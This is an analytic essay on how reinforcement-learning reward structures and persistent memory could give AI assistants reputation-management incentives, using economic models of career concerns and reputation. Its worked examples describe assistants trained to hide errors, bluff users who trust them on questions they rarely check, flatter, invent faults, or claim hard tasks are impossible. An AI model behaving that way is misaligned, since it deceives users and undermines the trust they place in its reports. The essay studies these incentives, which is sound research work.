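# Persistent memory, multi-session rewards and reputation incentives in AI agents

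## Why a model trained on single rated answers has no reputation to protect

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on ratings of what it writes. The evaluator is the person or program that produces these ratings, which may be a user, a paid rater, a scoring model trained to imitate people's judgements, or an automated grader.

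People behave differently when their evaluator remembers what they did. An employee stays late in March partly because the manager who notices will set her pay in December. Economists explain much of working life by such incentives. Whether a language model can face similar pressure depends on how its training connects one answer with the next, and the best-documented training method does not connect them.

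### How the training works

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The clearest example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that became the template for later assistants, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team hired about 40 contractors. The base model first learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked batches of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

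In the last step, the language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine how probable each next token is) so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with an unrelated prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the same process for ChatGPT, though there the rating combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

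### One choice, one reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert's illustration is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Switching the heater on changes the temperature, and so changes the state in which the thermostat acts next. Textbooks call such a change a transition and the whole chain of states and actions a trajectory. An episode is the stretch of behaviour that the designer treats as one unit and rewards. Over an episode the agent should maximize the expected value (E) of its summed rewards:

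E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to one received now. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. Turning the heater on in a freezing room earns no reward for several minutes, so the thermostat can learn to do it only if training passes some of the later reward back to the earlier action. Deciding which earlier actions to reinforce for a given reward is called credit assignment.

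RLHF on single answers removes most of this. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, the reward model's score is the reward, and the episode then ends. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model just wrote. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, which in its idealized form is unchanged by each play. The bandit is "contextual" because the model sees the prompt before choosing its answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the set-up in the same terms, with no transitions and a single reward for an entire response. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) recounts that researchers used this framing before chatbots to improve machine translation from user feedback, with a full translated sentence as the action.

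The objective shrinks accordingly:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the set of prompts and y from π(· | x)

It is the expected reward of one answer y to one prompt x. There is no sum over time and nothing to discount. In practice developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but that term does not look ahead either. The basic rule for updating the weights follows from the objective:

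∇J(π) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The right-hand side gives the update to the model's weights. Each answer contributes a term that adjusts its probability in proportion to its own reward, and no term links an answer to the reward of a later one.

A reader who opens the training code may find a discount factor of 1, which looks like the setting of a very far-sighted agent. Lambert explains that it applies to the tokens inside one answer, which the algorithm treats as parts of the same action. An opening sentence can therefore earn credit for making the evaluator look kindly on the paragraph below it. It earns none for anything after the answer ends. (The episode that a designer marks out need not match the stretch of time over which training really exerts pressure, which Joe Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode.)

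The reward model doesn't store a record of past answers either. Its score depends only on the prompt x and the answer y, so the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score whether the trained model's last thousand answers were excellent or fraudulent. A human rater's general goodwill toward a model also tends to be lost. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). If a rater trusts one model and would rate all its answers higher by the same amount, that increase cancels out when all the answers being compared come from that model.

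A model's answers can affect later rewards in one way. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the procedure, collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers and training a new reward model on them. Answers from the first round then affect the scoring in the second. But the first round's updates happen before the second-round rewards exist, so they don't reinforce the model for influencing those rewards.

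Including conversations in the training data doesn't by itself give a model a reputation to protect, either. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, which treats everything before the last reply in a dialogue as one long prompt and trains only that reply. A model trained this way can learn how to answer a user who has become suspicious, but it gets no reward for preventing that suspicion in an earlier turn.

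It is unclear how far current commercial assistants still fit this description. In 2024, Gao and colleagues wrote that most preference-based methods treated every task as a single turn. Methods for training over many turns now exist, but companies do not publish their full training recipes. The single-answer case is therefore best taken as a baseline.

The claim is only that rating answers one at a time gives a model no additional reason to cultivate an evaluator's opinion for later. The model still has an incentive to please the evaluator now, so if flattery scores well, it learns to flatter. It may also write as if it had a reputation to protect, for reasons unrelated to this stage of training. Its earlier training text came from people, who do guard their reputations, and the penalty for drift helps preserve what it learned from that text.

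### What the employee has and the model lacks

Unlike a model trained on single rated answers, an employee whose manager remembers her past work has a reputation to protect. If she hands in a sloppy report in September, her manager will read her October report with more suspicion than it deserves, and the sloppy report will still count against her at the annual review. She can foresee this, so she checks the September figures twice. The worker in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) acts for the same reason, to influence what others learn about her ability and therefore her wage.

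Designers of AI systems sometimes also rely on reputation to deter bluffing. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes updating an agent's standing after every checked outcome in networks where AI agents delegate work to one another. The reasoning is that memory makes a one-shot bluff a losing strategy in the long run. That holds for an agent that adjusts its behaviour to long-run consequences. But a model trained on single answers would keep bluffing if bluffs had scored well in training, and the network would only learn to avoid the model.

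So a remembering evaluator is only part of what the employee has. Three conditions separate her position from the model's:

1. Carry-over: earlier behaviour changes how the evaluator judges later behaviour.
2. Credit: training reinforces the earlier behaviour for the later reward.
3. Inference: the judgement changes because the evaluator is learning about a lasting trait.

Impression management is behaviour that is reinforced or chosen because it makes an evaluator's later judgements more favourable, whether or not it helps with the task. Carry-over and credit together are enough to produce it. Reputation in the economists' sense also requires inference.

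A test for carry-over keeps the later answer fixed, word for word, and varies what came before it. If the rating changes, there is carry-over. The test matters because an early turn can also raise later ratings legitimately, by making the later answer better. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of conversations with language models, gives the example of a clarifying question that brings out constraints the user hadn't stated. Rewarding that question for the better answer teaches the model to plan, which is unobjectionable. In a real conversation the two effects will often occur together, since a thoughtful question also makes a good impression.

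Suppose an assistant notices an error in its previous answer and can either admit it or say nothing. Admitting it earns a rating of 0.6 now, and the reassured user rates the next answer 0.8. Saying nothing earns 0.7 now, but the user later finds the error and rates the same next answer only 0.5. Training that rates each answer alone ignores the first choice's effect on the later rating, so it favours silence, 0.7 to 0.6. If training also credits the first choice with the later rating, weighted by γ, admission is worth 0.6 + 0.8γ and silence 0.7 + 0.5γ, so admission is better whenever γ is above one third. Now suppose the user never finds the error, and an admission only shakes her confidence, so she rates the next answer 0.8 after silence and 0.5 after an admission. Silence is then worth 0.7 + 0.8γ and admission 0.6 + 0.5γ, so raising γ strengthens the incentive to hide the error. Credit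 for later reward can therefore encourage or discourage candour, depending on what the evaluator can find out. Holmstrom likewise holds that career motives can do good as well as harm.

### Reputation and other kinds of carry-over

In economics, an agent's type is a lasting trait, such as ability or honesty, that the evaluator cannot observe directly. Reputation is the evaluator's current belief about that type. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which an agent's public reputation for a kind of task is its expected skill given the evidence so far, with older evidence counting for less.

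Much carry-over involves no such belief, and so is not reputation. A user may open the same assistant every morning out of habit. She may have grown attached to it and rate it warmly without any view of its accuracy; OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the concerns that sycophantic behaviour can raise. Or months of flattery may have changed her taste, so she now prefers flattering answers from any source. All of these can raise later ratings, and if training credits the earlier behaviour for the increase, the result is impression management.

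One way to distinguish a belief about a model's accuracy from attachment to its name or a taste for flattery is to tell the evaluator that a different model now sits behind the same name. The belief should lose most of its force, because the evidence for it was about the old model, but the attachment and the taste for flattery can survive. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* uses this logic in its design. When a provider swaps the model behind an advertised service, earlier evidence expires and the service has to prove itself again. The distinction matters in practice because the economic models derive their predictions from how beliefs respond to evidence, and there is no good reason to expect habit or affection to respond in the same way.

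A rater can also infer a speaker's type without any carry-over from earlier interactions. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who hears one message each from an expert and a quack, has a rough private hint about the truth, and must pick the speaker she thinks is the expert. Its leading application is a human rater choosing between two chatbots' answers to one query. Although the paper belongs to a literature on "reputational" communication, the judge's belief forms and determines the speakers' rewards within a single comparison, and their past behaviour plays no part. Hörner and Onuchic note that beliefs about expertise often matter because they affect a later choice, such as which AI system to deploy. Carry-over would enter there, but it would shape the AI system's behaviour only if training tied that later choice back to the answers that led to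 it.

### Four changes that may restore the conditions

A session is one continuous conversation or work period between a model and a user, and persistent memory keeps information after it ends. The agents in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), for example, keep reflections, skills and workflows for later tasks. Conversation-level reward gives one score to a whole exchange, so an early turn can receive credit for how the exchange ends. User-level metrics measure a person's response to the assistant over time instead of the quality of one reply. One such metric is retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days. Long agent tasks extend a single episode over many actions. *Long-MDR* (2026), for example, trains research agents over 75 or more turns of tool use.

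## What economic models of career concerns and reputation predict

When carry-over, credit and inference are all present, an agent gains by influencing what its evaluator believes, which may make its work better or worse. In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that managers will often work hard even if no contract ties their pay to results, because they care about their standing in the labour market. Bengt Holmstrom put this idea into a mathematical model, which he wrote up in 1982 and published in 1999. He found that Fama's conclusion holds under some narrow assumptions but fails in general. Economists call the incentive in his model "career concerns", meaning the motive to perform now because performance changes beliefs about one's ability, and so one's later pay.

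### Holmstrom's model

A manager works for several periods. In period t her output is

yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ

Here η is her ability, which stays fixed in the basic version, aₜ is her effort and εₜ is luck. The evaluator is a competitive labour market whose firms see her output but none of its three parts. She doesn't know her ability either, and she and the firms start from the same belief about it, a normal distribution with mean m and precision h. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a confident belief has high precision. Luck averages zero and has precision hε. Effort costs her g(a), and each further unit costs more than the last. Firms cannot make pay depend on output. They pay her at the start of each period, and competition pushes the wage up to the output they expect from her.

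We can solve the two-period case backwards. In the second period she already has her wage and no later wage to influence, so she makes no effort. The market foresees this, so it sets the second wage equal to its estimate of her ability after seeing y₁.

To form that estimate, the market first subtracts the effort it expects her to have made, a₁*. What remains is a noisy measure of ability, which it averages with its starting belief:

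w₂ = (1 − k)m + k(y₁ − a₁*), where k = hε / (h + hε)

The weight k is large when the market knows little about her and output is a reliable guide to ability. An extra unit of effort raises y₁ by one unit and the second wage by k, which is worth γk to her in the first period. She keeps adding effort until the last unit costs exactly that much. Writing g′ for the cost of one more unit, the condition is

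g′(a₁*) = γk

Suppose γ is 0.9, the starting belief and luck are equally precise, and the disutility of effort is g(a) = a²/2. Then k is 0.5 and g′(a) is a, so her effort is 0.45 in the first period and 0 in the last. The efficient level is 1 in both periods, because at that level the marginal disutility of effort equals the extra output it produces.

If γ is 0, effort is 0 throughout. Effort is also 0 if the market already knows her ability exactly, because k is then 0 and her output cannot change the market's estimate of her ability.

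These zeros may not apply when the agent is a language model. Holmstrom's manager gets nothing in the current period for her current output. A model trained on ratings is rewarded immediately for each answer, so it still has an incentive to score well when γ is 0.

### Effort that fools nobody

The manager's effort does not mislead the market about her ability, but stopping would lower the market's estimate of it. Suppose the market starts with a correct estimate of 2 for her ability, and luck is neutral. If she makes the expected effort of 0.45, her output is 2.45. The market subtracts 0.45 and still estimates her ability at 2.

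If she makes no effort, her output is 2, but the market still subtracts 0.45 and treats the remaining 1.55 as evidence of her ability. It gives that evidence a weight of one half and lowers its estimate to 1.775. Her second wage falls by 0.225, a loss worth about 0.20 in the first period, while the effort would have cost her only about 0.10. Holmstrom compares her position to a rat race.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole named this kind of behaviour signal jamming, because the agent interferes with the evidence others learn from. Unlike ordinary signalling, in which an agent who knows her own quality spends money or effort to demonstrate it, signal jamming requires no private knowledge of that quality.

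The effort in the worked example produces something useful. If she instead put the same 0.45 of effort into polish that raised measured output without raising its real value, she would work just as hard and nobody would benefit. Holmstrom illustrates this with a version of schooling in which studying adds nothing to productivity. Students still work hard for grades because employers judge them by grades, but the work is a pure social waste.

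The market avoids being misled only because Holmstrom assumes it knows how much effort to expect. Suppose instead that it naively expects none. An extra unit of effort still raises the second wage by k, so she still chooses 0.45, but the market now credits none of her output to effort and overestimates her ability by 0.225. Someone chatting with an AI assistant is probably closer to this naive market, since they can rarely tell how much of a good impression comes from training aimed at making one. In this model, warning evaluators to discount polish corrects their beliefs but doesn't change the incentive to polish.

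### How the incentive changes with time

In a longer career, output in one period affects the market's estimate in every later period. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, fixed an indexing error in Holmstrom's published condition. For a manager with fixed ability and no retirement date, the corrected version is

g′(aₜ*) = γ·hε/hₜ₊₁ + γ²·hε/hₜ₊₂ + γ³·hε/hₜ₊₃ + …

where hₛ is the precision of the market's belief at the start of period s. Each observed output adds hε to that precision, so the fractions shrink as the record gets longer. With the numbers used above, effort is about 1.56 in the first period, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.15 in the fiftieth. She overworks at first, well past the efficient level of 1, because her early results count towards every later wage. Later the market has largely made up its mind and she coasts.

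Effort need not fall to zero over time if ability drifts. Old evidence then becomes less informative, so the market never becomes certain of ability and the incentive settles at a steady level. If the drift keeps the market's weight on the newest output at one half, effort settles at about 0.82. Holmstrom shows that this steady effort is higher when ability is more changeable and when output measures it more accurately. It reaches the efficient level only when γ equals 1, the special case in which Fama was right. A company that keeps replacing the model behind its assistant may produce a similar effect, since users who know about the updates have reason to keep watching for changes in quality.

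Career concerns also affect which tasks an agent is willing to attempt. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a manager decides whether to invest a firm's money in a project that pays +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. If she is talented, the chance of success is s, which only she can see. If she isn't, it is one half. The firm would like her to invest whenever s is above one half. But when s is only slightly above it, a failure hurts her reputation as much as it would at much better odds, because nobody else can tell the difference. So she invests only when s is higher. The market realizes this and treats a failure as stronger evidence against her, which makes her require even better odds. In the only equilibrium, she never invests, even though she isn't risk-averse. An AI agent in the same position would avoid difficult tasks, or claim that they couldn't be done.

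### Agents who imitate another type

In Holmstrom's model, the manager and her evaluator are equally uncertain about her ability. In a second family of models, the agent knows its own type and the evaluator has to guess it, so the agent can deliberately imitate another type.

The standard example is a monopolist with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to enter the market. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets, say, 2. If it enters and the monopolist accepts the competition, the rival gets ½ and the monopolist 0. If it enters and the monopolist starts a price war, the rival gets −½ and the monopolist −1. Intuitively, the monopolist should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

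The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this doesn't follow. In the last town, the monopolist has no later rivals to deter, so it will accept entry. The rival in the second-to-last town knows that a fight there could not change what happens in the last, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so no reputation forms.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having rivals believe there is a small chance that the monopolist is a "strong" type that prefers fighting. An ordinary monopolist can now gain by imitating the strong one. In the last town, the rival enters unless it thinks the chance of a strong monopolist is above ½. In the second-last town the threshold is ¼, and with n towns left it is (½)ⁿ. With ten towns left, the threshold is 1 in 1,024, so rivals who see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist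 is strong all stay out until the last few towns.

The imitation breaks down gradually near the end. If rivals start with a 10% suspicion that the monopolist is strong, the first one to enter is the third from last. An ordinary monopolist then fights with probability one third. If it fights, the next rival raises its estimate from 10% to 25%, because a strong monopolist would certainly have fought and an ordinary one might not have. If it gives in, everyone knows it is ordinary, and all the remaining rivals enter. The results are the same if one rival has many chances to enter instead of many rivals having one each, so a single evaluator with a good memory is enough to create the incentive. But Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival that might itself be a tough type. Both sides then have a reputation to defend, and they can end up in a long price war that costs each of them money.

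Patience matters here too, but through a threshold, whereas in Holmstrom's model effort rises smoothly with γ. With these payoffs, an ordinary monopolist gives in at the first challenge if its γ is below one third. Above one third, it is willing to fight as long as enough towns remain.

The same journal issue carried a companion article by Milgrom and Roberts (1982), *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, which Kreps and Wilson recommend for its richer institutional detail. They also credit it with precise arguments that a reputation can work even if every rival knows the monopolist is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Private knowledge that an agent is bluffing may therefore not be enough to keep the bluff from working.

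A reputation for toughness helps the monopolist at its rivals' expense. When the type worth imitating is trustworthy, the same logic can benefit the evaluator, at least for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied an agent whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also worked out when the agent gains from exploiting that credibility.

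Suppose, as a simplification, that a hostile adviser can gain x by lying about the present question but would then lose all future influence, which is worth V to him from the next period on. If his discount factor is γ, he tells the truth as long as x is less than γV. With V at 10 and γ at 0.9, he is honest about every question worth less than 9 to him and lies about the first one worth more. An adviser with γ = 0 would lie at the first opportunity, so he would be easier to catch while the stakes were low. A long honest record on small matters is therefore weak evidence of how an adviser who values future influence will behave on a large one.

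The rivals in Kreps and Wilson's model see exactly what the monopolist did. Often an evaluator sees only a noisy result, and a bad one may be due to bad luck. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that an imitator's reputation doesn't last under these conditions. The intuition is that an evaluator who is almost sure that an agent is committed to good work will blame luck for a single poor result, so a trusted imitator is tempted to lapse occasionally. But if the lapses make poor results even slightly more frequent, a long enough record will show it. The evaluator slowly learns the truth, and the imitator loses its reputation.

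### When honest agents distort their advice

In the models so far, the agent that pretends is the one with something to hide. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser with nothing to hide may also have reason to mislead. His opening example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she said so, a policy maker would take her advice seriously, but he would also think her more likely to be racist and discount her advice on other matters. If she cares enough about those other matters, she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement.

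In Morris's model, the truth about some question is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. An adviser gets a private hint and reports 0 or 1 to a decision maker, who wants his action to be as close to the truth as possible and sets it equal to the probability he now gives to 1. An unbiased adviser shares this goal, while a biased one always wants the action to be as high as possible. The decision maker then learns the truth but never sees the adviser's hint, and the two play once more with a new question.

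Suppose the hint is right three times in four and the adviser is equally likely to be biased or unbiased. In the second round, the adviser has no reason to protect her reputation, so an unbiased adviser reports her hint and a biased one says 1 whatever the hint was. A report of 1 moves the decision maker's action to 0.58 if he thinks the chance that she is unbiased is one half, and to 0.70 if he thinks it is nine in ten. An adviser who cares only about good decisions therefore still benefits from a reputation for being unbiased.

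In the first round, suppose that the unbiased adviser is truthful. If both rounds matter equally to the biased adviser, he says 1 every time, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the following reputations:

| First-round report | Chance that the adviser is unbiased, as the decision maker now sees it |
|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.50 |
| 0, right or wrong | 1.00 |
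| 1, and the truth is 1 | 0.43 |
| 1, and the truth is 0 | 0.20 |

An adviser who says 1 damages her reputation even when she is right. Being right helps it a little, but saying what biased advisers say hurts it more.

With the numbers above, honesty remains the unbiased adviser's best policy until the later decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the present one. It could easily matter that much if the second round stands for a long series of later decisions. Morris proves that once the future matters enough, the first-round report contains no information. If unbiased advisers say 0 almost regardless of what they know, the decision maker learns little from a 0. A biased adviser also loses his reason to say 1, since nobody would believe him. The decision maker therefore ignores the report, and the unbiased adviser has made her advice useless without improving her reputation.

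AI assistants could face the same problem with praise. Suppose a user suspects her assistant of flattery and shows it an excellent essay. A flatterer would praise it too, so even honest praise would make her trust the assistant a little less. If training rewarded the assistant for her later trust, it might learn to invent faults. Concern for reputation can also push experts away from the caution Morris describes. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the offensive position to help their reputation.

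Morris also considers the benefits of letting the decision maker learn about his adviser. A biased adviser may moderate his advice to look better, and the decision maker gets some evidence about whom to trust. Whether these gains outweigh the harm from honest advisers who misreport depends on the model's parameters.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which the wish to look good now destroys all the value of the relationship. In its main example, motorists visit a mechanic one after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs he made but never learn which ones the cars needed, so every engine replacement, even a necessary one, makes an honest mechanic seem a little more likely to be dishonest. When one more would drive away his future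 customers, he is tempted to give a tune-up to a car that needs an engine. The motorists can predict this, and a mechanic who does the wrong repair to protect his reputation is no use to them, so they stop coming even if he is honest.

*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* shows that the problem remains in the same game when motorists can see only recent periods. A long memory still leads to collapse, because motorists stay away after bad signs, and their absence keeps the next ones away too. With a short memory, motorists never learn enough to change their decisions, so the mechanic has no reason to distort his repairs, but his reputation is also useless. No length in between lets motorists learn something valuable without tempting the mechanic to distort his repairs. For AI systems with persistent memory, this suggests that capping how far back an evaluator can look may do little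 good if the evaluator still can't tell which behaviour was right.

Ely and Välimäki assume that motorists are one-time customers, and show that such losses can be avoided in models where every party has long-run objectives. A customer who expects to return has a reason to risk a repair to learn about the mechanic, while a one-time customer would bear the whole risk and only others would benefit from what was learned.

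### What decides whether reputation helps or harms

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, divides these models into two groups. In the first, which includes Holmstrom's, reputation leads to more effort and better outcomes. In the second, which includes those of Morris and of Ely and Välimäki, it leads to the wrong kind of effort, or "pandering". Agents in the second group are no less far-sighted than those in the first. The groups differ mostly in what the evaluator can observe and in whether an agent has to do good work to look good.

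Seeing the outcome is often not enough to tell whether advice was honest. Morris's decision maker always learns the truth, but honest advisers may still misreport because he never learns what the adviser knew when she spoke, so a false report might have been an honest mistake. Morris notes that honesty can be sustained if the adviser's information is perfect, since any false report must then be a lie, or if she can later prove what she saw. The motorists have even less information, since they see only the repair. A person using an AI assistant may be in either position. She may learn that a forecast was wrong but not whether it was reasonable when it was made, or she may follow a recommendation and never learn what the alternative would have brought.

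The kind of evidence evaluators see also affects how an agent behaves once it has a good reputation. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, modelled a firm whose past investments determine the quality of its product. A firm with a high reputation invests less when customers learn through good news, such as an occasional breakthrough, because more good news would barely improve its reputation, but it invests more when they learn through bad news, such as an accident, because that would damage its reputation most. Evaluators who notice only failures may therefore keep a trusted agent careful, but they give a distrusted one little reason to improve.

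A small extension of the worked example shows how far a manager's measured output can diverge from the real value of her work. Suppose she can put effort into substance, which adds to that value, and polish, which adds only to what the market measures. Each has a separate quadratic cost of the same form. If both raise measured output equally, she puts 0.45 into each, and the polish is wasted. If the market inspects the work closely enough to ignore two thirds of the polish, her effort on it falls to 0.15. If instead the market can barely judge substance, so that a unit of it adds only a tenth of a unit to measured output, her effort on substance falls to 0.045 while polish stays at 0.45. Raising γ makes her more far-sighted, which increases both kinds of effort in the same proportion and leaves the mix unchanged.

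Car inspections in California are a real example of the problem. The state wants accurate emissions tests, but most drivers just want to pass. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where they had previously passed than to one where they had failed. They also responded to how often a firm failed cars overall. An inspector who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one when customers remember his past verdicts.

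An AI assistant can face both situations in one conversation. If it writes code that the user will run against her own tests, it largely has to be competent to look competent, so concern for her later opinion should make it more careful. But if it reassures her about a symptom she will never get checked, a confident tone may earn as much trust as a correct answer. The earlier example of an assistant deciding whether to admit an error depended on the same difference.

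## When training credits earlier behaviour with later reward

Holmstrom's manager works harder when γ is higher because she cares about her next wage. Training can have a similar effect on a language model even if the model doesn't care about anything. The training algorithm makes actions more likely when they are credited with high reward, and the designer chooses which later rewards count towards an earlier action.

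### How a policy gradient assigns credit

Algorithms built on the update rule for single answers are called policy gradients. When a model takes many actions in a row, the rule stays the same, but each action's return takes the place of its reward. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motivations that training might produce, explains, the return is the familiar discounted sum of rewards, starting from the action itself. It leaves out every reward that came before the action, since the action could not have caused it. One round of training then runs as follows:

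1. The model works through a whole trajectory while the software logs each state, action and reward.
2. For each action, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that point on, multiplying by γ once for every step of delay.
3. It usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average result of several attempts at the same task. Practitioners call the difference the action's advantage.
4. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

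Developers of agents often give a single reward at the end. *EPO* (2025), a method for training agents over many turns, sets γ to 1 and credits every turn of a task with the final outcome. *AdaStep* (2026) also starts from a reward of 1 for success at the last step and 0 otherwise. This way of assigning credit is crude, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, notes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Newer methods, such as the one in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), try to estimate a separate advantage for each step.

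Training makes an early action more likely if trajectories containing it tend to end with higher rewards. This doesn't require the algorithm or the model to represent why the action helped, and it is enough to teach a model to impress its evaluator.

### A concession that pays off in the next session

Suppose an assistant has two sessions with the same user, and the user remembers the first session. In that session she points out a trivial error, and the assistant can concede or argue. Arguing makes it look more competent and earns 0.9, while conceding earns 0.8. In the second session the assistant gives the same answer either way, but she rates that answer 0.8 if the assistant conceded earlier and 0.5 if it argued. As in the earlier example of admitting an error, conceding lowers the first rating by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.3.

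Let p be the probability that the model concedes, and suppose that training can adjust only the log-odds of conceding. The average update is then

p(1 − p) × (credit for conceding − credit for arguing)

If the model starts out conceding half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. The direction of the update depends on which rewards count:

| Rewards counted for the first session's action | Credit for conceding | Credit for arguing | Average update to the log-odds of conceding |
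|---|---|---|---|
| First session only | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.025 |
| Both sessions, γ = 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.010 |
| Both sessions, γ = 1/3 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Both sessions, γ = 0.9 | 1.52 | 1.35 | +0.043 |

Training discourages the concession when each session is rewarded separately, but encourages it when reward is summed over both sessions and γ exceeds one third, the same threshold as before. The user, the memory and the ratings are the same in every row.

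The reward formula can also contain an incentive that is too weak for training to pick up. Suppose each session's rating varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and γ is 1. Conceding is then worth 0.2 more than arguing. If the return covers two sessions, about 36 examples of each choice are needed for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the return covers twenty sessions and the concession affects no rating after the second, about 360 are needed, because the other eighteen sessions add only noise. Summing reward over a long relationship may therefore teach a model less about managing that relationship than the formula suggests, unless the developer has a lot of data.

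### Spending trust without learning to build it

Memory combined with per-session reward gives a model an incentive to bluff users who trust it, but not wary ones. Suppose a model starts a session with a stored note that the user accepts its answers without checking them, and she asks a question it can't answer reliably. A trusting user would rate a bluff 0.9 and a wary user would rate it 0.4, while either would rate an admission of uncertainty 0.7.

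Per-session reward trains the model to bluff when the note shows that the user trusts it and to be candid otherwise. The model can learn this because the note is part of the prompt. But the earlier behaviour that earned the trust gets no credit for the 0.9 reward, so training doesn't teach the model to build trust. Training also doesn't penalise the bluff if the user discovers it and starts the next session warier.

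Sobel's hostile adviser, by contrast, has to value the future, or he would never tell the truth long enough to become credible. The model doesn't have to, because the user's trust can have other sources. She may have been optimistic from the start, or an earlier, more careful version of the model may have earned her trust. Some honest behaviour also scores well immediately and builds trust as a by-product. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the related point that even a truly myopic system can influence its users.

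Summing reward across sessions only partly corrects this. Suppose a discovered bluff lowers the next session's rating by 0.4. If the user always finds out, the loss is 0.4γ, which outweighs the 0.2 gained by bluffing once γ exceeds one half. If she finds out one time in four, the expected loss is only 0.1γ, so bluffing increases the expected total reward at any γ. Training on the summed reward would then favour bluffing on questions that users rarely check.

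Summed reward also gives the model an incentive to control all the states and rewards that follow an action in the same episode. *MONA* (2025) proves this for ordinary reinforcement learning and proposes a myopic alternative.

### What counts as an episode

The word "episode" can hide the difference between these cases. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that a designer chooses to reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which a model must optimize to avoid being actively punished by training. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months but cannot be longer, because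 no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

Redwood Research similarly defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode doesn't have to match a transcript. If a model does a task and then receives a separate reward for checking its own work, the transcript contains two episodes. If several transcripts contribute to one score, they form a single episode. By this definition, the reward determines whether the two sessions with the user who spotted the error are one episode or two, regardless of what the designer calls them.

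Carlsmith warns that the intuitive episode can be misleading. The usual way of training language models also rewards computation at one token that helps predict later ones, so the models can face pressure to look further ahead even if someone calls the prediction of a single token an episode.

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that training must favour a policy because it collects more reward overall. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can take +1 for itself each day or give +10 to the next day's agent. Giving collects more reward overall, but Carlsmith's understanding is that policy gradients with a one-day episode teach the agent to take the +1. He has some doubt, because an agent that begins the day with an inherited 10 does better than expected, so perhaps training reinforces whatever policy got it there.

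In the simplest case, the inherited reward adds noise to the updates but doesn't change their average. Suppose the agent gives half the time and inherits the 10 half the time, so its average reward is 5.5. On a good day, when it inherits the 10, giving earns 10 and taking earns 11, both above average. On a bad day they earn 0 and 1, both below average. Training does reinforce a single act of giving on a good day, but it reinforces taking more, and since the two probabilities must add up to 1, only the difference matters on average. The average update to the log-odds of giving is −0.25 on both good and bad days. The inherited reward cancels because the policy gradient compares actions from the same starting point, and yesterday's choice doesn't affect that comparison.

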